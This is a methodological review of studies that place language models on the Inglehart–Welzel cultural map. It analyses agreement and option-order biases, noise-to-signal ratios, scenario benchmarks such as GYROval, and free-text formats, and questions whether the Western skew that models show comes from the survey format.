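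Second, the biases ran in both directions, with some models leaning toward high answers and others toward low ones. Such biases poorly explain a shared skew, unless value questions produce a more uniform bias. That is possible, because bias varied with the subject. On the same index, it averaged 0.51 for the risk tests and 0.30 for the personality tests. A model's bias was also more stable within one type of test than between types, so we can't apply these estimates to the World Values Survey.

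Reversed items do not rule out the rival explanation that a model has learned which answers sound acceptable, since such a model would give the acceptable answer whichever way an item is keyed. Meyer and colleagues point out that this tendency is measured as a trait. A model that has learned to sound tolerant would therefore pass this test, whether or not tolerance guides anything else it does.

### Do models lean toward agreeing?

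Agreement bias is the response bias that survey researchers know best, and one would guess that models trained to please their users have it too. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nine tasks with legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun used a neutral question, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void, and four rewordings, which asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, whether the model didn't agree, and whether the model disagreed.

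In English, the models gave between 31% and 203% more "no" answers to the plain yes/no version than second-option answers ("void" in the example) to the neutral version. Four of the five models also gave more "no" answers to the "disagree" version than second-option answers to the neutral one. Braun concluded that models lean toward the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

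However, the "disagree" comparison is doubtful. "No, I don't disagree that it is valid" means "valid", which was the first option in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times in the neutral version but answered "no" only 1,476 times in the "disagree" version. It therefore said "no" less often than its neutral answers predict, as did the other four models.

"Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" form a forward and a reversed item, so the half-sum from Meyer and colleagues' method applies. If a model favored neither "yes" nor "no", its shares of "yes" answers to the two versions would add up to 100%. The table shows the result for English, calculated for this report from Braun's published counts. It leads to a different conclusion from his.

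| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Lean toward "yes", in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 59.0% | +13.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41.7% | 78.4% | +10.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.3% | 52.7% | +14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 92.1% | +15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 56.5% | −0.9 |

Four of the five models lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. In Polish, the same calculation shows all five leaning toward "yes", by about 3 to 31 points. In German, the direction varies.

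The pull toward "no" that Braun reported may have been a preference for the first option in his neutral version, which always listed the same option first. Removing that preference would make the option less popular in every rewording, and in English all five models chose it less often in all four rewordings. Braun didn't swap the order of the neutral options, so his data can't confirm this. The recalculation could also show a spurious lean if a model misinterprets the double negative in "disagree". Each version had only one wording, and legal clauses are very different from values.

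None of the ten questions behind the cultural map asks for a "yes" or an "agree", so agreement bias is unlikely to affect positions on it directly. It is more likely to affect the studies that use the whole World Values Survey. Zhou and colleagues, for example, could have checked for it by pairing the statement about men who cannot father children with its opposite.

### Which way the ten map questions run

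Meyer and colleagues did not examine how well the cultural map itself separates response bias from content. The following analysis of the prompts that Tao and colleagues published is original to this report, and no study has confirmed it.

The first step is to settle which answer counts toward which end of each axis. In *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel associate survival values with low well-being, low trust and intolerance of homosexuality, and traditional values with deference to authority, patriotism and the rejection of abortion. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees with this in the survival answers it lists for happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* reproduces the original survey wording, which uses the same numbers as Tao and colleagues for happiness,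 national pride and the importance of God.

| Question | Answer at the self-expression or secular end | Its label | Its place in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Survival to self-expression* | | | |
| Happiness | Very happy | 1 of 4 | First |
| Trust | Most people can be trusted | A | First |
| Petition | Have signed one | A | First |
| Homosexuality | Always justifiable | 10 of 10 | Last |
| Aims for the country | More say for the people, free speech | 2 and 4 | Second and fourth |
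| *Traditional to secular-rational* | | | |
| Respect for authority | Bad thing | 3 of 3 | Last |
| Importance of God | Not at all important | 1 of 10 | Last |
| Abortion | Always justifiable | 10 of 10 | First |
| National pride | Not at all proud | 4 of 4 | Last |
| Qualities for children | Independence and determination, without obedience or religious faith | None (words) | Scattered |

The last question's autonomy index runs from −2 for obedience and religious faith to +2 for independence and determination, according to IHSN's survey codebook entry, *autonomy index (y003)* (2013). The other seven qualities on the list don't affect the score. A model that named the first five qualities would score +1, because they include independence and none of the other three scored qualities. Naming the last five would give −1.

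Suppose a model follows a fixed rule regardless of the questions' content. This is plausible, given the five models that answered a whole personality test with one number. Each question scores +1 for the answer in the table, −1 for the opposite end and 0 for a mixed choice of national aims. Halving the autonomy index gives it the same range. The score on each axis is the average over the questions to which the rule applies. For example, a preference for high numbers doesn't apply to questions with lettered options, so those are left out.

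| Rule | Self-expression score | Secular score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Always the last option | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Always the highest number | 0 | +0.5 |
| Always the lowest number | 0 | −0.5 |
| "A" among letters, otherwise the highest number | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| First option on short lists, 10 on ten-point scales | +0.8 | −0.3 |

These scores show directions, not map coordinates. Tao and colleagues measure each answer from the human average, so an answer that few people give moves a model further than a common one. They also give every question some weight on both axes. People who accept homosexuality often accept abortion too, so a 10 on abortion may also raise a model's self-expression score. The equal weights used here have a precedent in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which averages the standardized answers on each axis.

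A model that answers without regard to a question's content can still score like a real culture. If it always chose the last option, it would combine secular values with survival values, a pattern Inglehart and Welzel attribute to countries with a long experience of communist rule. If it chose "A" and high numbers, it would land in the same corner of the cultural map as the rich societies of Protestant Europe.

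Only the rule in the last row makes all four single-answer questions on the first axis point toward self-expression. That rule is worth taking seriously because it produces a strong lean toward self-expression and none toward secular values, which is close to what the survey studies found. It also isn't absurd, since a model might favor the top of a short list and 10 on a long numerical scale.

But this rule could explain the shared skew only if nearly all models followed it, and the biases that Meyer and colleagues measured differed in direction from model to model. The simpler rule of always choosing the first option fails for the four models that always answered 10 when Nguyen and Ahmad asked about homosexuality, because 10 comes last in that prompt. A fixed rule also wouldn't explain answers that change when the prompt names a country.

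Recoding the answers doesn't remove these biases from the map. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, for example, flips answers where necessary so that high scores always mean secular or self-expression values. The flip comes after the model has answered, so a preference for "A" on the trust question is still scored as self-expression.

Two of the ten questions do work as a forward and a reversed item. The prompts on God and abortion both use a scale from 1 to 10 and both describe 10 first, but a 10 is the traditional answer on God and the secular answer on abortion. For these two questions, the formulas become

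secular position = 5.5 + ½ (abortion − God)

bias = ½ (abortion + God) − 5.5.

A model that answers 9 on abortion and 2 on God has a secular position of 9 and no bias. One that answers 10 on both has a position of 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 4.5. The pair is imperfect because many religious people accept abortion and some atheists oppose it. It also tests only the secular axis, on which models agree least.

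The self-expression axis has no such pair. The trust and petition questions both have the self-expression answer at "A", and the happiness and homosexuality questions, which run in opposite numerical directions, use scales of different lengths. A proper test would ask the model each question twice, with the scale reversed the second time, so that 1 means "always justifiable" and "A" means that one must be very careful. A tolerant model would then switch from 10 to 1 on homosexuality, while a model biased toward the number 10 would still answer 10.

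## Repeating the cultural map with the noise measured

In May and July 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the procedure of Tao and colleagues on twelve models to measure how much a model's answers to the ten map questions vary when the questions stay the same. Three models were proprietary (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and nine were open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The open models included four from Chinese developers and AceGPT-7B, a Saudi-Chinese model trained for Arabic. Nguyen and Ahmad kept every scale in its usual direction, so their data can't separate tolerance from a preference for the number 10.

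Each model answered the questions under 30 versions of the instructions. Each version paired one of ten descriptions of the respondent, taken from Tao and colleagues, with one of three tones. The standard tone was plain, the friendly one used phrases like "We'd love to hear what you think", and the combative one asked for a direct and decisive answer. To measure random variation, the researchers also sent one fixed version ten times with different random seeds, the starting numbers for the software's random choices. That makes 40 queries for each model and question, or 4,800 in all.

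### Ten models on one side of the map

Ten of the twelve models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, which the researchers built from 88 countries. The table gives their positions in the standard tone. Its last column counts the questions on which a model's noise-to-signal ratio (NSR), defined below, was above 1.

| Model | Survival to self-expression (x) | Traditional to secular (y) | Questions with NSR above 1 |
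|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
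| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | – | – | 4 of 9 |

All ten models are in the self-expression half. Nguyen and Ahmad don't test whether chance could explain this, but their coordinates allow a rough check. The average country is at x = 0.38, because principal component scores average zero and the rescaling formula adds 0.38. The ten models average 2.97, which is 2.59 units further right. Their standard deviation is 1.47, so the standard error of their average is 1.47/√10 = 0.46, and the gap is more than five standard errors. The models are not fully independent, since three are Qwens and two are GPTs, but even if the ten counted as only five independent models, the gap would be about four standard errors.

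The same calculation for the secular axis gives a gap of 0.60 units, with a standard error of 0.65. Six models are on the secular side and four on the traditional side, so there is no good evidence of a shared lean on that axis.

Being in the self-expression half is also a weaker result than being close to Western countries. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the average position of their ten models is only 0.39 units from (3.35, 0.50), the position they give for the GPT models in Tao and colleagues' study. But the individual models are on average 2.1 units from that point, in different directions. Only GPT-4o (0.45 units away) and Yi-6B (0.08) are within one unit of it. Yi-6B, a Chinese model, has the noisiest answers in the panel, so its near-perfect match is probably luck, especially as the two studies' maps are not quite on the same scale.

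### How far tone moves a model

Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, the largest shift in the panel and about the same as the 2.40 units Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Taiwan. The largest shift for Qwen2.5-3B was only 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models toward self-expression and secular values.

Did any model leave the self-expression half? Nguyen and Ahmad show the shifts only in a chart, but the published numbers settle the question for eight of the ten models. Seven are more than 2.41 units to the right of zero, so even the largest shift in the panel, pointed straight at the survival end, would leave them on the self-expression side. Qwen2.5-3B is at 1.81 and barely moves. That leaves Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28 and Gemma2-2B at 0.88. Either could have crossed, although it would have had to move against the average direction.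 (With the average country as the dividing line instead of zero, Qwen2.5-1.5B would join the undecided models by a margin of 0.07 units.)

The tones also differ in more than politeness. The standard prompt tells the model it is an average person responding to a survey question. The friendly versions ask for "your genuine perspective" or "your unique perspective", and the combative ones for "your true answer". A model could reasonably interpret these as requests to give its own opinion instead of guessing an average person's. If so, part of the 2.41 units comes from asking a different question. The effect is still a problem for anyone who wants to report one position per model, because the survey gives no basis for choosing between the two questions.

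### The noise-to-signal ratio

For a model m and a question q, Nguyen and Ahmad define

NSR(m, q) = ( σ_seed + σ_prompt ) / σ_culture.

The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of the model's answers over the ten seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 versions of the instructions. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. When the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the average answers do across models.

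GPT-4o's answers about national aims had a σ_seed of 0.42 and a σ_prompt of 1.14, while the spread between models was 0.67. The NSR was therefore (0.42 + 1.14)/0.67, or about 2.3. On homosexuality, GPT-4o answered 10 every time, so its NSR was zero.

There were 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to calculate a ratio. The median ratio was 0.87. In 49 pairs (42%) the ratio was above 1, and in 14 (12%) it was above 2. The highest ratio, 5.56, was for AceGPT-7B on the abortion question.

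The proprietary models had a lower median than the open ones (0.46 against 1.05), but two models from the same family differed widely. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six questions and GPT-4o-mini on two, although both were queried in the same way. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may reword its replies more often and so cause errors when software extracts the numbers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

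The 42% depends partly on the formula. Independent sources of noise normally combine as √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which is smaller than their sum. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper bound. With the square-root formula, their published table gives roughly 37 pairs above 1 (32%) instead of 49. Some sampling noise is also counted twice for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because they ran at their default temperature while the instructions varied, so their σ_prompt already includes it. The open models ran at temperature zero for that test.

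The ratio also describes a single answer, whereas a position on the map averages ten versions of the instructions. If the errors in those versions were independent, averaging would reduce them by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so an NSR of 2 for one answer would correspond to about 0.6 for the average. Averaging within one tone does not reduce the effect of the tone itself, so the 2.41-unit shift is a bigger problem for exact positions than the 42%.

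### The most and least reliable questions

| Question | Spread between models (σ_culture) | Median NSR | Models with NSR above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities to teach children | 0.36 | 0.00 | 25% |
| Respect for authority | 0.59 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Homosexuality | 2.16 | 0.57 | 27% |
| Signing a petition | 0.54 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Happiness | 0.59 | 0.87 | 33% |
| Importance of God | 1.90 | 0.95 | 42% |
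| Trust | 0.44 | 0.96 | 42% |
| National pride | 0.70 | 1.05 | 64% |
| Aims for the country | 0.67 | 1.18 | 50% |
| Abortion | 1.46 | 1.38 | 55% |

The question about children comes out best because seven of the twelve models got the same score every time. Their answers may still have varied, since only four of the eleven qualities count toward the score. A model can replace "hard work" with "imagination" and "thrift" with "good manners" without changing its score.

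The poor reliability of the aims question may be partly an artifact of the scoring. The map's index has three levels (materialist, mixed and post-materialist). With one point between levels, 30 answers can't have a standard deviation above about 1.02, but the table lists 1.14 for GPT-4o and 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most likely explanation is that the noise calculation used the number of the aim that the model named first. A switch from "more say for the people" (2) to "free speech" (4) would then count as a two-point change, although both aims are post-materialist.

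Even though the abortion question has a ten-point scale and a large spread between models, the noise was larger than that spread in six of the eleven models with a ratio. This fits Moore and colleagues' earlier finding that models' consistency depends heavily on the topic.

### A skew that all models share counts as no signal

Suppose three models average 8.8, 9.0 and 9.2 on a question where humans average 4. The standard deviation of the three averages is 0.2. If each model's noise is 0.3, the NSR is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and the question fails the test. Yet every model is at least 4.8 points above the human average, which is 16 times the noise.

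The test correctly shows that, with noise of 0.3, it is hard to say which of the three models is the most tolerant. But the formula doesn't include human answers. A displacement that all models share adds nothing to the spread between them, so it doesn't change the ratio.

The ratio also depends on which models are in the panel. Adding a fourth model that averages 5.0 raises the standard deviation from 0.2 to 2.0 and lowers the NSR of the first three from 1.5 to 0.15, although those models have not changed.

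*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes a similar pattern in experimental psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the color of the ink a word is printed in, and they find blue ink harder to name when the word is "red". *Reliability and statistical power* explains that this effect is easy to demonstrate even in small samples, but individual scores often have low reliability when people repeat the test. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* attributes the low reliability to small differences between participants. When everyone slows down by a similar amount, the slowdown is easy to detect, but it is hard to tell who slows down most. Similarly, a lean toward self-expression could be easy to detect in a group of models even if it is hard to rank the models by how strongly they lean.

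*Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that low reliability also matters for group comparisons, because it weakens the measured differences. Noise widens the spread within each group, so the same gap looks smaller relative to that spread. In this literature, noise would make it harder to show that Chinese and American models differ and would make a shared lean look weaker in standardized units than it is, but it would not push ten models in the same direction.

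A low ratio can also mislead. Qwen2.5-3B's ratio never exceeded 1, and its answers to seven of the ten questions didn't vary at all. It scored 3.96 on the secular axis, so high that Nguyen and Ahmad had to mark it at the edge of their chart. A fixed habit, such as always choosing the same position in the list, would produce the same stability. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their ratio tests reliability, not validity.

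They nevertheless recommend leaving out questions with an NSR above 1 before drawing conclusions about culture, which would remove a median of four questions per model. This makes some sense for estimating a model's exact position, although two models scored on different sets of questions are no longer comparable. It is bad advice for testing whether models share a skew, because the filter tends to discard the questions on which models agree with each other, however far their answers are from people's. A better test for a shared skew would divide the distance between the models' average and the human average by the uncertainty of the models' average.

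### Western values or extreme answers?

At 6.05, GPT-4o-mini is 5.67 units to the right of the average country. On Tao and colleagues' map, the distance from Jordan to GPT-3.5-turbo, which was next to Sweden, was 5.14. Even allowing for the different scales, it is hard to believe any country is close to GPT-4o-mini.

This is partly because the map compares a single set of answers with country averages. Over several questions, this can place a model farther out on the map than any country, even if its answers are ordinary for an individual.

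In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) combined the possible levels of ten cultural traits, such as religiosity, trust and national pride, into 93,312 invented people. They then had the open model gpt-oss-20B answer the map questions as each person. The resulting points covered a much larger area than the real countries do, and people with extreme traits tended to fall near the edges. The pattern was broadly the same with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

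Their results also suggest that GPT-4o-mini resembles a very happy and trusting respondent. Characters with those traits gathered in the corner that combines self-expression with traditional values, and those who were also very proud of their country were at the far right of the map. GPT-4o-mini, at (6.05, −1.72), is in the same corner, while the countries of Protestant Europe are on the secular side. Greco and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20B, without a character to play, landed on the secular side of the self-expression half.

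So distance from the center is a poor measure of how Western a model is. A model at 6 may only give the top answer more consistently than one at 3, and is not twice as Western. The side of the map a model falls on is more informative, because extreme answering alone doesn't determine which end it chooses. It could do so mainly through the direction in which the questions run, for example if a model habitually chooses "A" and high numbers.

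Researchers could compare models and countries on the same basis by asking each model for a distribution of answers without naming a country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* asked for distributions for specific countries and survey waves, and converted each one into an average before placing it on the map. With no country named, a model that estimated that 60% of people are trusting would then get the same score as a country where 60% are. This would measure the model's estimate of how people in general would answer, which may differ from the values it expresses when it answers for itself.

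### Refusals, rewordings and changed answers

Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B have no position on the map because Llama did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under any of the 30 instructions, and AceGPT did not answer the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad treat these gaps as undefined instead of scoring them as zero variation, which would have made unanswered questions look perfectly reliable.

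The researchers describe the refusals as ideologically targeted and suggest that safety training blocks the questions that best distinguish cultures. Llama's refusals fit that description much better than AceGPT's. AceGPT gave a usable answer to the happiness question in 6 of 30 cases and to the authority question in 15, but it answered the petition and national aims questions every time. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal whenever their software couldn't read it, so some of these gaps may be formatting failures. Some refusals also depended on chance. With random sampling, AceGPT answered the national pride question in five of ten runs, and Llama answered the homosexuality question in three of ten.

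The claim of a shared skew covers only the ten of twelve models that could be placed, and the models with missing answers may not lean like the rest. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad replaced AceGPT's missing answer with a neutral value and got a position of about (0.5, 1.5), only 0.12 units to the right of the average country. This is weak evidence, because the neutral value itself pulls the model toward the middle.

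Mistral-7B's record 2.41-unit shift also calls for some caution. The model gave a usable answer to the question about God in only 18 of 30 cases. Those answers had a standard deviation of 3.74 on a ten-point scale, where the largest possible value is about 4.6, so they must have jumped between the two ends of the scale. The model's erratic answers to this one question may therefore account for much of the shift, probably along the secular axis, where the question counts most.

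That question also provided an accidental experiment. To get around AceGPT's refusals, the researchers at first asked about "the role of God". With that wording, the median NSR was 1.45 and the highest value was 7.31. When they went back to the original "How important is God in your life?", the median fell to 0.95 and the maximum to 3.16. Apart from this, the 30 versions changed only the instructions and never the question, so σ_prompt probably understates how much wording matters. (Nguyen and Ahmad add that the unreliability moved to the abortion question. As far as their published figures show, abortion just became the worst question once God had improved.)

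A question can look reliable across the panel and still be unstable in one model. The question about homosexuality had the third-lowest median NSR, largely because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral always answered 10 when they gave a usable answer. (The paper lists Phi3-Mini as a fourth, but that model's answers have a standard deviation of about 1.5 in the paper's own table.) Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, answered differently under 25 of the 29 other instructions than it did under the first.

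Nguyen and Ahmad call these differences "sign flips", which sounds too dramatic, since even a change from 7 to 8 counts as one. The standard deviation of all 30 answers was 1.23, so the 25 differing answers were, on average, at most about 3.3 points away from the first one. Claude may have crossed the middle of the scale, but it can't usually have gone from one end to the other. A high flip rate can also mean that the first answer was unusual.

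### Is the skew a fact about the survey?

Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the Western lean mainly to the survey as researchers give it to models, and less to what the models learned from training data. They base this partly on the Chinese models, which also landed in the self-expression half, and on AceGPT, which did not move toward Arab countries even with the missing answer filled in.

Nguyen and Ahmad's measurements don't establish that reading. They measured noise in detail, but noise can't explain why all ten models are on the same side. A bias in one direction could, but it would have to come from features that they kept fixed: the choice of questions, the order of the options, the direction of the scales and the language, which was English even for models built for Chinese or Arabic. A habit of favoring "A" and high numbers, for example, would look stable under all 30 instructions and all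 ten seeds. To show that the survey produces the skew, researchers would have to change those features and find that the skew disappeared. Nguyen and Ahmad's claim that the skew is robust "within the prevailing protocol" is better supported.

The panel is also a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Nine of the twelve are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and models of that size tend to be the most sensitive to format. The only larger test on the same map is reported secondhand by Tunguz (2026), an investor, who says The Economist gave 25 frontier models the World Values Survey and found most of them in the self-expression half. The models were far apart, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash furthest toward self-expression. DeepSeek R1 was almost in the same place as GPT-4o but far from V4 Flash, another DeepSeek model.

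Tunguz concludes that training and alignment choices predict a model's position better than its laboratory does, but his summary gives no estimate of the noise. If a change of tone can move a model by two units, the gap between the two DeepSeek models could reflect their training, or it could be smaller than the gap produced by asking either model the same questions in two ways.

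## Scenarios and free-text answers in place of survey questions

If the questionnaire produces the Western skew, the skew should weaken or disappear when researchers use other methods. Some researchers describe a situation and make the model choose between two courses of action. Others ask the model for advice and let it answer in free text.

### Choosing between two courses of action

Wang, Zhu and colleagues introduced the scenario format in CDEval, a 2024 benchmark with 2,953 short scenarios about Hofstede's six dimensions. According to *GYROval*, a later benchmark that borrows the format, GPT models wrote the scenarios and people checked them. Each scenario offers two reasonable options, one for each end of a dimension. A model's score is the share of its choices at one end, adjusted for the prompt templates. Because the scenarios are new, a model can't just repeat survey answers from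 its training text. But scores depend heavily on the topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's score for uncertainty avoidance differed by 0.27 between topics.

*GYROval* (2026) applies the format to the two axes of the cultural map. Its 224 scenarios cover every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight values. Four of the values, including agnosticism and skepticism, belong to the secular axis. The other four, autonomy, choice, equality and voice, belong to an axis from obedience to emancipation, which is the benchmark's version of the self-expression axis. The researchers gave the scenarios to twenty models, most of them released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Russian models.

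The researchers wanted to know whether the models keep the same order when the circumstances change. They ranked the models separately under each role, theme, language and temperature, and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W. Without ties, it is

W = 12S / ( m²(n³ − n) ),

where n is the number of models, m is the number of rankings, and S measures how much the models' rank totals differ. If all the rankings agree, some models collect very high totals and others very low ones, and W is 1. Unrelated rankings give a W of about 1/m, so the same value means more when there are more rankings. A simple conversion gives the average correlation between pairs of rankings, (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

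| What changed | W expected by chance | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis | Rank correlation (and ceiling), emancipative axis | Rank correlation (and ceiling), secular axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4 rankings, 20 models) | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |
| Theme (7 rankings, 20 models) | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Language (2 rankings, 11 models) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
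| Temperature (2 rankings, 11 models) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |

Each ceiling is the highest correlation that perfectly stable models could reach. The ceilings are below 1 for roles and themes because each role and theme has its own scenarios, which adds chance differences. All the results are well above chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, and GPT-5 and Sonar Pro were always in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. T-Lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th place to 4th on the emancipative axis when its role changed.

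The scores shifted much more between roles than the top and bottom of the ranking did. Averaged over both axes and all models, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.80 when the model judged someone else's behavior, 0.67 when it gave advice, 0.62 when it chose on a person's behalf and 0.57 when it acted as an agent. Some models were far more sensitive to the role than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 0.07 between roles and GigaChat 2 Max's by 0.46. A model can therefore seem quite liberal when judging other people and much less so when acting as an agent, and neither role is more clearly its default.

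Eleven of the models also answered a Russian translation of the same scenarios. If English prompts caused the skew, Russian prompts should weaken it, but ten of the eleven models moved slightly toward the emancipative end and seven moved toward the secular end. The average size of the change was about 0.03 on the emancipative axis and 0.04 on the secular axis, and no individual model's change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. All the models read the same translation, so an oddity in the Russian wording could have moved them in the same direction. An earlier study by the same team, which used Hofstede's dimensions, found that changing the language often mattered more than changing the model. The team suspects that the short attitude questions in that study were more sensitive to language than scenarios are.

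### A score that nearly equals the share of second options

The stable ranking could come from the order of the options rather than from values. *GYROval* always lists a scenario's two options in the same order. Of the 141 scenarios in which the secular or emancipative option could be identified automatically, 129 list it as Option 2. A model that tends to pick the second option will therefore look secular and emancipative.

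The benchmark's score nearly equals the share of second options. Averaged over the models, the two differ by at most 0.006 for any role and 0.002 for any theme.

Suppose two models' answers don't depend on the content, and one model picks Option 2 in 60% of cases and the other in 80%. If Option 2 is the secular or emancipative choice 91.5% of the time, the first model scores 0.915 × 0.6 + 0.085 × 0.4 = 0.58 and the second scores 0.75. Their ranking would stay the same in every role and theme, at any temperature and in Russian, so a stable position bias would produce high agreement between the rankings.

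The content clearly has some influence, because a fixed preference for one position can't explain the shifts between roles. Sonar Pro picked Option 2 in 35% of cases as an agent and 68% as a judge of other people. But its choices could easily reflect both the content and a position preference, and that preference could account for many of the differences between models. The second options are also slightly longer on average and contain about twice as many hedging words, so a preference for longer or more cautious answers would have a similar effect.

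The researchers tried both orders of the answer options in a pilot study and found no substantial effect, but they have no record of which models or how many scenarios it included, so it could have missed a moderate bias in some of the models. They plan to repeat the test with swapped options. In the original study, most models answered each scenario 30 times at temperature zero, and the typical model gave the same answer 99.5% of the time. Swapping the options in half of those runs would have tested for order bias without adding any runs.

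The same problem affects the study's experiment on the internal activity of four smaller models. The researchers measured the difference between a model's internal activity when it chose one option and when it chose the other. Adding this difference to the model's activity during new questions reversed its choice in 50% to 100% of cases. They take this as evidence that the benchmark measures values that the models represent internally. But the emancipative answer is nearly always Option 2, so the difference may only represent "choose the second option". In three of the four models, the intervention worked best at or near the first layer, before the model has processed much of the scenario's meaning.

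Even with the order corrected, the benchmark could not show a Western skew, because no people have answered its scenarios. All twenty models chose the secular or emancipative option more than half the time overall, with shares from 55% to 84%, but the human average could be higher than half. If Egyptians chose those options 70% of the time and Swedes 90%, a model at 66% would be more traditional than either. The models also don't always fall on the same side of the midpoint. When acting as agents, five of them, including GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, picked Option 2 less than half the time.

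### Scenarios in random order, and the people who answer them

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* avoids a fixed answer order by randomly choosing which of each scenario's two options to label A. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave the letters A and B. They used 300 test scenarios based on ten World Values Survey topics, and tested three small open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

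When asked direct survey questions, the three models fell toward the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. When given scenarios instead, all three moved further in that direction. A stable preference for a letter or a position can't explain this shift, because random assignment makes such a preference favor each end about equally often.

It is hard to say how much stronger the skew is, because the researchers converted the probability of choosing an option into a position on the original survey scale. Someone who slightly favors the secular side might answer 6 out of 10 on a survey and still choose the secular option in nearly every scenario. Qwen, for instance, answered 5 or 6 on 40% of the direct questions. Replacing a ten-point scale with a choice between two options moves mild preferences toward the ends of the scale, in people as well as in models, but the countries' positions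 on the map still come from the survey.

Some evidence suggests that people's answers change with the format. *LKValues* (2026) describes a pilot survey in Sri Lanka in which many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when asked about it directly, but endorsed it more strongly when the question described a situation. The researchers think the respondents were unfamiliar with the term, not opposed to the idea. If people elsewhere react similarly, part of the gap between models' answers to scenarios and people's answers to surveys comes from the scenario format.

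The scenarios may also measure something other than the survey questions they replace. One scenario tests how important religion is to a model by having it decide whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. A devout Hindu in a mostly Christian country might welcome that change for religious reasons, but supporting it counts as secular. As a check, 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both the survey questions and matching scenarios. Their survey answers significantly predicted their choices on six of the ten topics, so there is no good evidence that the two formats measure the same thing for the other four.

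In both this study and *GYROval*, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and experts or researchers selected from them. A model's idea of how a traditional person behaves may be Western, and hardly anyone will choose a traditional option that sounds harsh or clumsy. *Value Portrait* (2025) instead started from questions that people had put to chatbots or sent to advice columns. Its developers related each possible response to the measured values of human participants, which shows what the response expresses to people and not only to its author. According to *GYROval*'s overview, they had first asked GPT-4o to write responses that expressed particular values, but only 11.25% of the attempts succeeded.

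### Removing the answer options

Free text removes position and label bias because there are no options to order or label. However, a model answering in free text may not take a side. CDEval checked six free-text replies from GPT-4 and found that five were balanced. Röttger and colleagues saw many similar replies on the Political Compass.

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) used the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions to compare closed multiple-choice questions with less constrained formats. They found stronger cultural alignment when the models did not have to pick an option, and that reordering the options made the models' answers inconsistent.

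Alignment can increase with any culture, so stronger alignment does not necessarily mean a stronger Western skew. Kabir and colleagues state their conclusion for cultural alignment in general, without saying that it applies mainly to Western cultures. Suppose Swedes average 0.8 on some question, Nigerians average 0.2, and a model's forced answers average 0.5. If its free answers average 0.7, it has moved toward the Swedes, and the skew is stronger. But if the prompt names a country and the free answers average 0.7 for Sweden and 0.3 for Nigeria, alignment has improved with both, and the model's answers when no country is named may not have changed.

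The result is still some evidence that multiple-choice questions do not create a cultural resemblance on their own. If they did, removing the options should have weakened the alignment. The result does not show whether the resemblance is to the West.

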